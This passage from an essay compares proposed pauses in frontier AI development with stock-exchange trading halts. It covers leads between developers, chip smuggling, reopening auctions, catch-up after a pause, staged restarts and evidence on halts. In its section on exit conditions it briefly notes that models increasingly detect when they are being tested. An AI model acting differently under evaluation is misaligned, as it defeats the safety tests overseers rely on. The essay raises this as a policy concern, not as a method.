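| 6 months | 3 months behind | Level | 0.5 months ahead |
| 1 year | 9 months behind | 3 months behind | 5.5 months behind |

After a six-month pause, a developer could be three months behind in general ability and still slightly ahead in cybersecurity. So a government considering a pause should look at the developer's lead in the ability it is worried about.

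The size of the leader's lead also limits how much good a lone pause can do. Suppose the leader is four months away from a dangerous ability and the nearest follower is three months behind. If the leader alone stops for a year, the follower gets there in seven months, so the pause delays the ability's arrival by only three months. Even a ten-year pause would not delay it any longer. If both stopped for a year, the delay would be a year.

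If the follower were slowed to half speed, it would need 14 months to reach the dangerous ability, and the leader's one-year pause would delay the danger by 10 months instead of three. Once the lead is used up, a government that wants more time has to slow the other developers, because extending its own developers' pause gains nothing.

A pause by the leading developer alone also affects who develops the dangerous ability first. If a follower develops it first and publishes its model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. That could be worse than if the leader had developed the ability a few months earlier and kept the model on its own servers.

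The pause would still give the leader's safety researchers up to three months to study its best model before a follower caught up. Whether that is worth the lost lead depends on how much the researchers could learn in that time.

### A pause in one country

If the United States stopped Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other American frontier developer on the same day, the pause would be uniform within the country, and no American company could use it to overtake another. But Chinese developers could carry on, so globally it would be a targeted restriction on one country. The time limit on a lone pause would then apply to the whole American industry, and Raschka's estimate puts it at about three months.

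Measures that only slow development can also use up the lead. The AI Futures Project estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would more than erase American companies' three-month lead. Amodei's plan therefore depends on chip controls that slow China down, an agreement with its government, or a lead in unreleased models that is longer than public scores suggest.

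Stock markets offer some evidence that if one country paused frontier AI development, others would slow down too. *The NYSE Closure and Global Liquidity* reports that when the NYSE is closed, shares become harder to trade in other countries' markets. The effect is larger for companies that also list their shares in the United States. The paper attributes this partly to investors elsewhere losing the information they get from American prices.

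Foreign AI developers learn from American companies too, by studying their research and imitating their products. But a foreign stock market loses American prices only until the NYSE reopens, while an AI pause of a year or more would give foreign developers time to do more of their own research, with help from any American researchers they hired.

### How customers, chips and staff get round a halt

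Customers can move within hours, as Anthropic's could during the June 2026 order, though it is unclear how many chose a competitor.

Foreign hackers who lost access to Fable 5 could also switch to the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 to look for software flaws. Kimi found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify, so the order denied hackers only what Fable did better.

Chips are harder to move, but smugglers manage it. Typically, a company outside China buys servers, states that it will use them itself, and then sends them to a Chinese buyer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached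 China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News.

If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as H100s, they could carry out four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using about 30,000 chips for 100 days. But many are probably weaker or scattered among small buyers, who cannot easily combine them for a large run. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. Like the wider gaps between quotes during the NYSE outage, these drawbacks can slow people down even if they find a way round a restriction.

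A developer can also leave the chips where they are and take its data to them. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. The engineers planned to train an AI model on the servers and take it home, so nobody had to smuggle chips into China. The remote access bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 is meant to close this gap.

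An American company could avoid a pause that applied only to data centres in the United States by using data centres abroad. Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem by extending some halts to every American exchange. When the exchange that lists a stock halts it because of pending news or a sudden price move, the others stop trading it too, although they can keep trading it during a technical outage or a delayed opening on the listing exchange. An AI pause could likewise apply to the developer, including its foreign subsidiaries and any computing it rents abroad.

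A rule is much harder to apply to people as they move between companies. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher at a paused company could soon work for another one. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. They stayed because Altman returned within days, but a long pause on one company could lead many of its employees to leave.

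Researchers who left a paused company for a follower would take their knowledge with them, which would speed up the follower. At one and a half times its normal speed, a follower could close a three-month gap in two months. If every American developer paused, researchers would gain little by moving between them, but foreign companies could still offer them work. A government could reduce these departures by paying paused companies to keep their researchers on safety work.

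### Whether others would follow the leader

All these calculations assume that the others keep going when the leader stops, but they might stop too. A company's warnings, like a country's, are easier to believe once it has stopped, and its competitors' employees and governments would want to know what it had found.

The European halts show that investors sometimes stop trading without being forced to. But those investors were waiting for a price they needed and expected within minutes. A competing AI developer would need some other reason to wait, such as fear of the same danger or pressure from its own government.

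An early case in AI is discouraging. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Six months later, two recent graduates published their own replica, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model that November. However, GPT-2 was too weak to frighten many people, and OpenAI had asked others to discuss how to release such models, not to stop building them.

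When one country has stopped testing nuclear weapons, others have sometimes followed and sometimes kept testing. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its tests and invited the United States to join it. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It announced another halt in October 1991. France suspended its tests in April 1992, and the United States did so that autumn. By then the Cold War was over, so the change in politics probably mattered more than the Soviet halt. Each country could also detect most of the others' tests with seismometers, while a secret AI training run is much harder to detect.

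A leader can pause briefly to find out whether others will join, without risking its whole lead. If it had a three-month lead and stopped for one month while the others carried on, it would still be two months ahead. It could announce beforehand that it would extend the pause only if named competitors also stopped and let inspectors verify this. A leader only a few weeks ahead would have to offer a shorter pause or get its competitors to agree before it stopped.

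## Starting again after a halt

A short pause causes little disruption only if work can restart smoothly. American exchanges learned this in August 2015, when their single-stock halts stopped trading as intended but often failed to restart it.

### How a reopening auction finds a price

During a halt people can still send in orders, but the exchange collects them instead of matching them one by one. It then holds a reopening auction, which sets one price for everybody. Suppose a stock with a reference price of $25.00 has fallen to $23.75, the bottom of its price band, and trading has paused. These orders are waiting:

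| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares holders would sell | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| $23.50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| $23.00 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| $22.50 | 11,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

More shares would trade at $23.00 than at any other price, so 8,000 shares trade at $23.00. A buyer who offered $24.00 also pays $23.00.

Sometimes the orders do not produce an acceptable price. NYSE Arca, which lists most American exchange-traded funds, explained what happens then in a proposal published in the Federal Register as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016). The auction price must fall within a range called a collar, which in the proposal's example runs from about $22.56, 5% below the price at which the stock stopped, to $26.25, the top of the old price band. The auction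 must also fill every order to trade at any price.

Suppose investors want to sell 15,000 shares at any price, and buyers will take that many only at $21.50. This is below the collar, so the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the bottom of the collar by another $1.19, to $21.37. If nothing has changed by then, the auction goes ahead at $21.50. If the price is still below the collar, the exchange extends the pause and lowers the collar again, as often as necessary.

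The top of the collar stays where it was, which stops the rebound from overshooting. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) found that prices tended to return to their pre-pause band after a pause, so many pauses probably came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers.

Throughout the pause, the exchange publishes the likely auction price and says whether the auction could go ahead. If the auction is short of buyers, traders can see this and send in buy orders.

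Corwin and Lipson (2000), in *Order Flow and Liquidity around NYSE Trading Halts*, found that traders placed and cancelled many more orders than usual during halts, and that many of the orders available at the reopening had been placed during the halt. The reopening price predicted later prices well. But unusually few shares were on offer near the best quotes, so a fairly small order could still move the price, although the exchange's own dealers seemed to supply some extra liquidity. The time allowed for gathering orders probably matters, since Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq trading halts*, found volatility more than nine times its normal level when stocks reopened after only five minutes of quotes.

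AI has no equivalent of the auction that exchanges use to reopen trading. An exchange can find a price before trading resumes because traders can submit the prices at which they would buy or sell. Nobody can find out how a new model will behave until it has been trained, so some of the evidence about whether it is safe to resume training will only be available after training has resumed.

### 24 August 2015

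On the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, S&P 500 futures hit their 5% overnight limit. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened down 5.2% and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. These figures come from an SEC research note, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduced.

There was no market-wide halt. Many NYSE stocks opened late, so the official index lagged behind the market and never showed a fall greater than 5.2%. There were, however, a record number of single-stock halts. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the NYSE, counted 1,278, compared with 39 on a typical day.

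About 1,060 of the halts were in exchange-traded funds and similar products. These trade like shares, but each holds a basket of other investments, so its price should stay close to the value of the basket. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 80% of these products did not halt. But according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 79 of the products listed on NYSE Arca halted five or more times each, and one fund halted 11 times.

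That analysis compared three funds that all follow the S&P 500. Two traded without a halt, and their prices stayed fairly close to S&P 500 futures. The third, IVV, halted twice, and its price moved far from theirs. Between the halts, the gap between IVV's buying and selling quotes reached more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two funds. Since the three funds held the same companies' shares, news about those companies cannot explain the difference. IVV may already have been short of buyers before its first halt, but they did not return when trading restarted.

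Several of the rules made restarting harder. NYSE Arca's collars kept each auction price close to an earlier price, even when buyers were offering much less. Many sell orders therefore went unfilled, and when the exchange reopened anyway, those orders could push the price straight into another halt. Exchanges also handled waiting orders differently. According to *Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article by two lawyers for ICI, the fund industry's trade association, some exchanges kept the orders until the main exchange reopened, while others sent them back to brokers. If the main exchange had not found a price after ten minutes, the others could start trading without one.

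The price bands also hindered the recovery, because they were twice as wide as usual until 9:45 and then narrowed. A heavily traded fund could fall from $50 to $45 without leaving its 10% band, but once the band had narrowed to 5%, it would hit the upper limit at $47.25 on the way back. One trader told Wilson and colleagues that bands like these meant "‘elevator down’ at the open and ‘stairs up’ at 9:45". More than half of the day's halts came after 9:45 and stopped a price that was rising.

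Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, might have steadied prices, but many cut back. Some feared that exchanges would later cancel their trades as errors, and others that a market-wide halt would leave them holding shares they could not sell. Another participant called for a "liquidity-based halt" instead of a time-based one.

The exchanges largely adopted this idea, and the SEC approved the main change in January 2017 (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). A pause now lasts until the exchange that lists the stock has found a price, however long that takes, and no other exchange may start before it. The only exception is a technical fault at the listing exchange. The exchanges also agreed on the widening collars described above, and traders can no longer ask to have a reopening trade cancelled as an error. The new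 procedures took effect on 20 November 2017 (Federal Register, 2018).

The MWCB Working Group reported that in March 2020, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each market-wide halt. This is encouraging, but those halts stopped the whole market at once, unlike in 2015, when funds were halted while most of their holdings kept trading.

### Markets that stayed shut for days or months

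A few stock markets have closed for much longer, usually because of a war or a financial crisis:

| Market | Closed | Reason | Price move on the first day back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31 July to 11 December 1914 | Start of the First World War | Up 4.4% |
| Hong Kong | 20 to 23 October 1987 | Worldwide crash | Down 33% |
| Athens | 29 June to 31 July 2015 | Greek debt crisis | Down 16% |
| Moscow | 28 February to 23 March 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | Up 4.4% |

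Some histories mistakenly show a 24% fall in New York stocks on 12 December 1914. Dow Jones later changed the list of companies in its index and recalculated earlier values only back to that day, so the 24% figure comes from comparing two different lists.

The two markets that rose had restricted selling. In New York, a committee set minimum prices for sales on the exchange. In Moscow, foreigners could not sell, nobody could sell borrowed shares, and only 33 companies' shares traded. The Russian government had also promised to buy shares. A calm first day under such rules is weak evidence of what people think the shares are worth.

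The New York exchange had closed because Europeans were expected to sell their American shares and take the money home in gold. By December, Europe was buying so much American food and equipment that gold was flowing back. Hong Kong's exchange, by contrast, reopened after only four trading days, and much of the crash came afterward. Before it reopened, the government had to arrange a HK$2 billion rescue of the fund that guaranteed index futures, because so many traders could not pay what they owed.

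In each case the closure and the bad news came together, so the first day's price move cannot show what the closure did. Comparisons with markets that stayed open help a little. Australian shares traded throughout October 1987 and lost roughly 42% over the month, against about 46% in Hong Kong. When Athens closed, a fund of Greek shares in New York kept trading and lost nearly a fifth of its value on the first day. So most of the fall in both Hong Kong and Athens would probably have happened without a closure. The closures mainly delayed the falls, and people who needed cash could not sell in the meantime.

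An AI pause that followed a disaster would be just as hard to judge. If investment fell afterwards, supporters and opponents of the pause would disagree about whether the pause or the disaster had caused the fall. The best comparison would be a country or company that had not paused, but if the pause applied to everyone, there wouldn't be one.

### What restarting would cost an AI developer

Unlike a trader who waits out a 15-minute halt and owes nothing extra, an AI developer that pauses still has to pay for its computers. If it rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, six months of rent comes to about $870 million. The developer can use some of the chips to serve customers or to study the safety of existing models, so the loss depends on how many stand idle. Contracts could state in advance who pays during a pause. Without such a clause, a company that has spent months paying for idle chips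 will be impatient to restart and may work less carefully once it does.

Staff are harder to replace than chips. Engineers who have kept a training run going across tens of thousands of chips know how such runs fail. Most of them would still be there after a two-month pause, but after five years many would have left or forgotten details, and their successors would be learning on the most powerful models yet. A pause that kept these engineers employed on safety research would make the restart safer and cheaper.

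If a government takes only one company's model off the market, that company can lose customers permanently, because those who have rebuilt their software around a competitor's model may not switch back when the restriction is lifted. A uniform pause on training gives customers little reason to switch, since every company's existing models stay on sale and no competitor has a new one to offer.

### Catch-up after a pause

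Orders accumulate during a trading halt, but one auction can clear most of them. During an AI pause, chips, data and better methods accumulate, and developers can use them all at once to train the first new model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, or about 2.4 times (the square root of six) every six months. If this continued through a six-month stop on large training runs, the same chips would do about 2.4 times as much at restart. A developer that was also doubling its number of chips each year would have 1.4 times as many, so together they would do about 3.5 times as much.

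This would make up for some of the lost time, though it would not put the developer ahead of where it would have been without a pause. A six-month pause might therefore delay later models by much less than six months. The next model would also differ more from the last tested one. A developer that normally starts a large run every three months gains a factor of about 1.6 in efficiency each time, but after the pause it would gain the whole factor of 2.4 in one step.

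The true figure may well be lower. Researchers often try out a new method on small models, but it can fail on large ones, and they could not test for that during the pause. Some efficiency gains come from training smaller models on the answers of larger ones, and the pause would prevent new, larger models. AI models now do a good deal of AI research, and the frozen models would do it less well than their successors. The yearly rate is also uncertain. The MIRI researchers cite a threefold improvement instead of a sixfold one.

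The table gives the gain from efficiency alone. In the last column, six months of the pause produce only as much progress as three normal months:

| Normal yearly gain | Six-month pause, research at full speed | Six-month pause, research at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Threefold | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

The figure could also be higher, because chips set aside for large runs would be free for thousands of small experiments. A developer that runs these experiments to avoid the cost of idle chips adds to the catch-up after the halt.

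Over a five-year pause, sixfold annual gains would multiply efficiency by almost 7,800. Research would surely slow long before that, but even a small part of such a gain would make the restart dangerous. A pause of several years therefore has to limit research on algorithms and the supply of chips as well as large training runs. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty restricts all three, whereas the 2023 open letter asked only for a stop to training.

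### A date, a test or an official's decision

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date. The 2023 letter did this, as do Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and its plan to restart pretraining in January. A date reassures investors, gives nobody a chance to bargain, and reduces the rush beforehand. But the pause ends on that date even if the danger remains, just as funds reopened in August 2015 while sellers still outnumbered buyers.

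Alaga and Schuett would instead let work restart when a model passes safety tests. The MIRI researchers would require years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is a far harder condition to meet. Conditions like these address the danger directly, but only if the tests are good, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The pause would also become a ban if nobody could meet the condition.

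Officials can also decide when a halt ends. Amodei would let an agency extend his 60- to 90-day wait, and the US government allowed Fable 5 back after Anthropic made a set of commitments. Officials can consider evidence that no test covers, but they can also give in to pressure or use a company's impatience to obtain concessions that have little to do with the original danger.

A written test does not remove the pressure either. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators listed 15 changes for NASA to make before it flew again. An outside panel found that NASA had completed only 12, and NASA launched anyway in July 2005. A large piece of foam broke off the fuel tank during the launch, as one had on Columbia's last flight. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flights again for almost a year.

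The exchanges' current rule sets a minimum length for the halt, a condition for reopening, and a procedure to follow if the condition isn't met. An AI rule could copy most of this, but not the widening price collar. An exchange can safely relax its limits because a price that buyers and sellers both accept is, for practical purposes, fair. But a model may still be dangerous even if its developer and auditor agree that it is safe. Relaxing a safety test a little every month would guarantee an end to the pause, but it would also let a patient developer eventually restart with an unsafe model.

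Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, objects to Anthropic's June proposal because it lacks exit criteria. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn argues that without them "a pause is merely a deferral". The proposal does not say what safety research must achieve before work resumes, how well people must understand how a model works internally, or who would verify either.

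Deferral can still be useful because it would give researchers more time to study existing models and governments more time to negotiate. Requiring a complete set of exit conditions first could also delay the pause until it was too late, since nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe. But Hahn is right about the main danger. If nobody knows what the time is for, less will get done during the pause, and the problem may be larger afterward because of catch-up.

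Governments could avoid most of this by settling a few points before they know the full conditions for restarting. They could name who decides, list the evidence that person must publish, and set a date on which the pause lapses unless someone renews it and gives reasons. If nobody can agree, the default should depend on the danger. Work should resume if a flaw might cause a few billion dollars of damage, but stay paused if a model might kill millions of people.

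In a uniform pause, everyone also needs to restart together. If either American or Chinese developers could restart months before the other's, the country with the later date would have little reason to wait. American exchanges solved a milder version of this problem by making every exchange wait for the one that lists the stock to resume trading. A treaty would have to give some body the power to decide when development resumes, and neither government would easily let the other control that body.

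### Restarting in stages

Exchanges often reopen in stages. The New York Stock Exchange started with bonds in November 1914, allowed share trading subject to minimum prices in December, and removed the last minimums the following April. Since October 2020, American index futures have reopened five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, so that share traders can see roughly where prices are heading.

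A staged restart would suit AI even better, because it would divide the catch-up into smaller steps. Suppose that efficiency has improved 2.4 times during a six-month pause. Regulators could limit the size of the first new runs and then raise the limit:

| Stage | Largest run, as a share of the largest before the pause | Equivalent size using the old methods |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | The same as before the pause |
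| Second | 64% | 1.6 times as large |
| Third | 100% | 2.4 times as large |

The first new model should be about as capable as the last one before the pause. If it is much more capable, methods have improved more than anyone thought, and regulators can lower the later limits before somebody trains a larger model. The first run partly makes up for the lack of an auction by giving regulators information while the stakes are still fairly low.

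Developers would dislike spending money on a model no better than the one they already sell, and each stage would take months of training and testing. The longer the stages lasted, the more a company could gain by cheating. Limits on the size of training runs would also not catch progress made through reinforcement learning, so each stage would need capability tests too. Stages still seem well worth it after any pause long enough for methods to improve noticeably. After a two-week pause, methods would have improved by only about 7%, and developers could resume without stages.

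### Practising a pause

The companies that process American market data rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. While preparing a 2019 rehearsal of what would follow a 20% fall, the exchanges found they planned to reopen the next morning in different ways. One data processor would also have rejected some official closing prices. They fixed both problems in March 2020. No fall of that size has triggered a halt under the present rules, so without the rehearsal they might have found the problems during a crash.

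Real halts can be practice too. Stocks reopened fastest after the last of the four halts in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group thought that experience might be one reason, since firms had been unsure at first how each exchange would treat their orders. But that was also the only one of the four halts that began after every stock had been trading for hours.

Some supporters of an early AI pause similarly argue that a short pause now would force companies and governments to develop ways to verify one, and would show doubters that pausing is possible. Their opponents answer that a pause which prevents no obvious harm will look like a false alarm and make the next one harder to arrange. China's experience supports this worry, since its market-wide trading-halt rule worked so badly in its first week that the regulator abandoned it.

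But China first used its rule during a real crisis, which rehearsals are meant to prevent. When exchanges rehearse, everyone knows it is a test, no real trading stops, and nobody has to claim that the market is in danger. Frontier developers could do something similar by stopping their large training runs for two weeks, starting on an agreed date. They regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume from the latest copy with little lost work. Renting 100,000 chips that stood idle for the two weeks would cost about $67 million.

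A two-week trial pause could show whether inspectors can tell that a training run has stopped, whether contracts allow developers to stop, and whether everyone restarts when they should, though it is too short to reveal much about departing staff or catch-up. The inspectors should also have to decide, on the evidence, whether each developer may resume. The organisers should arrange for one developer to secretly keep a run going, to see whether anybody notices.

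## Whether halts steady the systems they stop

A halt has steadied a market only if trading afterwards is calmer than it would have been without the halt. Researchers cannot observe how trading would have gone without the halt, so their answers depend heavily on what they use as a comparison.

The simplest comparison, between trading just before and just after a halt, is misleading because halts begin when prices are swinging most, and violent swings usually die down on their own. Suppose a stock normally moves 0.1% a minute, moves 1% a minute during a burst of selling, and then settles to 0.3%. If the exchange halts it at the height of the selling, trading afterwards will look calmer even if the halt did nothing. Similarly, if an AI pause followed a frightening incident and the next few months were quiet, the pause might get credit it did not deserve.

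### Why a stop might bring buyers back

In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) made an early case for halts, starting from the fact that buyers in a crash don't know what price they will pay.

An investor who thinks a share is worth $50 would normally buy it at $45. But when sell orders are pouring in, an order to buy at the market price might go through at $40 or at $54. The investor could set a maximum price instead, but would have to choose it without knowing how many others are selling, or why. Many such investors stay away, so sellers find even fewer buyers and the price falls further than the news justifies.

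In a reopening auction, investors can see the likely price before deciding whether to buy. The argument for halts is strongest for large shocks. When only a few people are selling, buyers already have a good idea of the price, and a halt mostly keeps them from trading.

The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that halts merely postpone volatility, as Hautsch and Horvath recount in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (2017). That view can be right or wrong depending on why prices are falling. If a company has lost its biggest customer, its shares should fall, and a halt only delays that. If a fund is selling because it needs cash, a halt gives buyers time to notice a bargain. An exchange often cannot tell these cases apart.

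Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that in most theoretical models, halts are harmful compared with unimpeded trading. Halts fare better in models where, as in real markets, some traders know more than others.

Traders can send in orders while trading is stopped, so researchers can check whether buyers gather during a halt. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2014) found that in the market-wide halt of October 1997, traders who post standing offers to buy or sell generally stayed inactive or withdrew. But that day was a poor test of the theory that buyers gather during halts, because the Dow had fallen only 4.5% when trading first stopped. The MWCB Working Group also quotes SEC staff who found little evidence that liquidity was running out.

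Orders on Nasdaq fit the theory better. Hautsch and Horvath examined five-minute single-stock pauses there between 2010 and 2014. Orders placed during a pause leaned towards buying after a price fall and towards selling after a rise. More than half of these orders were still in place when trading resumed. Traders eventually cancelled about 70% of them, compared with more than 80% of orders at normal times. Most of the orders therefore look like real offers, not attempts to test the market.

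### Trading in a single stock after a halt

Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts with "pseudohalts", periods of continued trading matched to the halts on time of day, length, and how far the stock had moved relative to the market. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but volume stayed higher into the third day.

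This is weaker evidence against halts than it seems, because the exchange chose when to call them, often in response to news. The price of a stock that has moved 3% on an unconfirmed takeover rumour has more left to adjust than that of a stock that has moved 3% for no clear reason. Lee and colleagues found that the amount of media coverage explained part of the volume and volatility, so the news probably caused some of the difference.

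Hautsch and Horvath reduced this problem by studying pauses that trigger automatically. They compared 195 pauses with 1,755 sudden price moves in the same stocks from January 2009 to May 2010, before the pause rule existed. Volatility was about twice as high after a pause as after the earlier moves, and it stayed high for about half an hour. The gap between buying and selling quotes was about 20% wider for an hour.

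Volatility was already higher before the pause began, which fits the magnet effect, and the gap between buy and sell quotes was about 10% wider. However, traders kept about 25% more shares on offer near the best prices. Hautsch and Horvath think traders were willing to leave larger orders in the market because they knew a pause would protect them if the price moved sharply. On this reading, having the rule in place helps more than the five-minute pause itself.

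The comparison may exaggerate the harm. The earlier price moves only had to exceed 5% in five minutes, while the first version of the pause rule required 10%, so some of the pauses probably followed bigger shocks than the earlier moves.

Brogaard and Roshak found a clearer benefit, according to a research review by Guillaumie and colleagues. The SEC introduced single-stock halts for some groups of stocks before others, so Brogaard and Roshak could compare stocks under the rule with stocks not yet under it. Extreme price moves were rarer and less severe under the rule. A halt rule could therefore steady a market overall even if trading is rougher after each halt.

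Guillaumie and colleagues, in a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority, compared the ten minutes before some 4,250 European trading halts with the ten minutes after. Volatility was lower after the halts, but the gap between bid and ask prices was wider, by about 1.7 cents on a €50 share in the first two minutes and 0.4 cents over the full ten.

The results were different on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, when exchanges called more than 1,000 halts. For stocks that halted several times in a row, volatility fell and the gap narrowed by about 30 cents on a €50 share. This is what Greenwald and Stein's argument implies for a large shock. But the European study has no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the panic fading on its own. Guillaumie and colleagues considered using near-halts as a comparison, as the London study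 did, but many European exchanges keep their thresholds for halting trading secret.

The reopening auctions themselves seem to have been useful. For large companies, they resolved about 30% of the uncertainty about the price ten minutes later, compared with about 12% for scheduled midday auctions.

### The whole market after a halt

In the exchanges' 2021 review of the March 2020 halts, the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other days between 24 February and 1 May. Second-by-second swings in quotes subsided quickly after trading resumed. On the three mornings with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers had not left the market.

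It is less clear how calm the market became. In the body of the review, the volatility of ordinary shares after the halts is described as close to that of the other turbulent days that spring, but in the conclusion it is described as close to January's level, before the crisis. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without a halt. The closest thing to a test is 11 March, when the index fell as much as 6.07% without a halt, but one day is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

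The exchanges also had an interest in the verdict, because they run the halts. The group recommended making their rule permanent without changes. Its outside advisers came from six financial firms, including BlackRock and Citadel Securities. The World Federation of Exchanges, which also judged the March halts a success, has the same interest. The group did report unfavorable facts, such as the further falls in the index after all four halts, but the people who run a safeguard should not be the only ones to judge it.

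*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which measures how much trading changed after a halt and subtracts the change in a comparison group to remove what would have happened anyway. Volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling quotes widened immediately after the market reopened. But investors also traded more, and they especially bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite making trading conditions worse at first.

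This is the best evidence that a market-wide halt can bring buyers back. It is still weaker than the best evidence on single stocks, because a market-wide halt stops every American stock at once, so any comparison has to come from another time or market.

Bauguess (2020), in *Financial Markets Functioning Well in a Pandemic*, was reassured by how closely the second halt resembled the first. Both times, prices fell steeply until trading stopped, then moved in both directions. Bauguess acknowledged that nobody could see what would have happened without a halt. The next trading day brought a third halt, and the index closed 12% down. Because the first two halts came in the same week of the same crisis, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

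Market-wide halts have done worse elsewhere. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the January 2016 halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. But *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that halts in a small stock market during the 1987 crash reduced the initial loss and the next morning's imbalance between buy and sell orders, though they made no difference in the long run.

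Studies with a comparison group mostly find that trading is more volatile just after a halt, while studies that only compare before and after mostly find that it is calmer. So halts probably do not calm prices in the first minutes after trading restarts. A better argument for halts is that they bring in buyers and that having a halt rule in place makes extreme price moves rarer.

Kodres adds that a halt can help even if it doesn't calm traders, because it gives computers time to process a backlog of trades. It also lets clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade will pay, check that their members can cover their losses and collect more money from them. This matters because a panic gets worse if investors start to doubt that their trades will go through. An AI pause could have a similar benefit by letting evaluators and security staff catch up, even if companies stayed just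 as competitive.

### What steadiness would mean in AI

AI development has no single price whose swings people can measure. A pause would have steadied it if safety researchers got more time with each model, companies felt less pressure to cut corners, and fewer projects were hidden from inspectors.

A pause could improve one of these while making another worse. A ten-year ban might give researchers plenty of time but drive some projects underground. Each therefore needs its own measure:

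- **Time for safety work:** the number of days between finishing a model and using it to build the next one, and the compute that companies spend on safety research.
- **Racing:** how long companies test a model before releasing it, and how often they shorten planned tests.
- **Hidden projects:** the number of advanced chips whose location or use inspectors cannot explain.

Someone would have to start recording these measures before the pause to have a baseline. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a chance to try this, since Amodei describes it as an experiment. Any competitors that don't adopt a wait can serve as a comparison group, though a small one. An outside body should choose the measures and publish the results, because Anthropic has an interest in the findings, as the exchanges did.

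### How much time the proposed delays would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and a longer delay for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would cause a delay of only two to three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this last delay.

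The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Amodei's wait would not cover every small improvement. The estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait assume it stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own research. All the figures are medians that nobody can check against a real pause, so they are best for comparing measures.

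Waiting for a new model can delay research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the old one. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, they finish work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. If the new model would make them only 10% faster, they lose about five days.

A waiting period therefore slows research most when each new model speeds it up most, which is when people most need the extra time. This may partly explain why the estimated delay is longer for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which comes later. Postponing one training run by a fixed amount of time doesn't adjust in this way.

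### Whether a pause would ease the race or worsen it

People disagree about whether stopping AI development would steady it. Some of their arguments rest on data, mostly from outside AI, and others on reasoning alone:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Some developers would carry on in secret | Data on chip smuggling, but none on secret frontier training runs |
| A false alarm would make the next pause harder | Two cases from stock markets |
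| Developers would sprint when the pause ended | Data on how fast algorithms improve, and reasoning about how much of this would continue during a pause |
| Safety research would suffer without new models | Reasoning, and a loose comparison with the years before 2020 |
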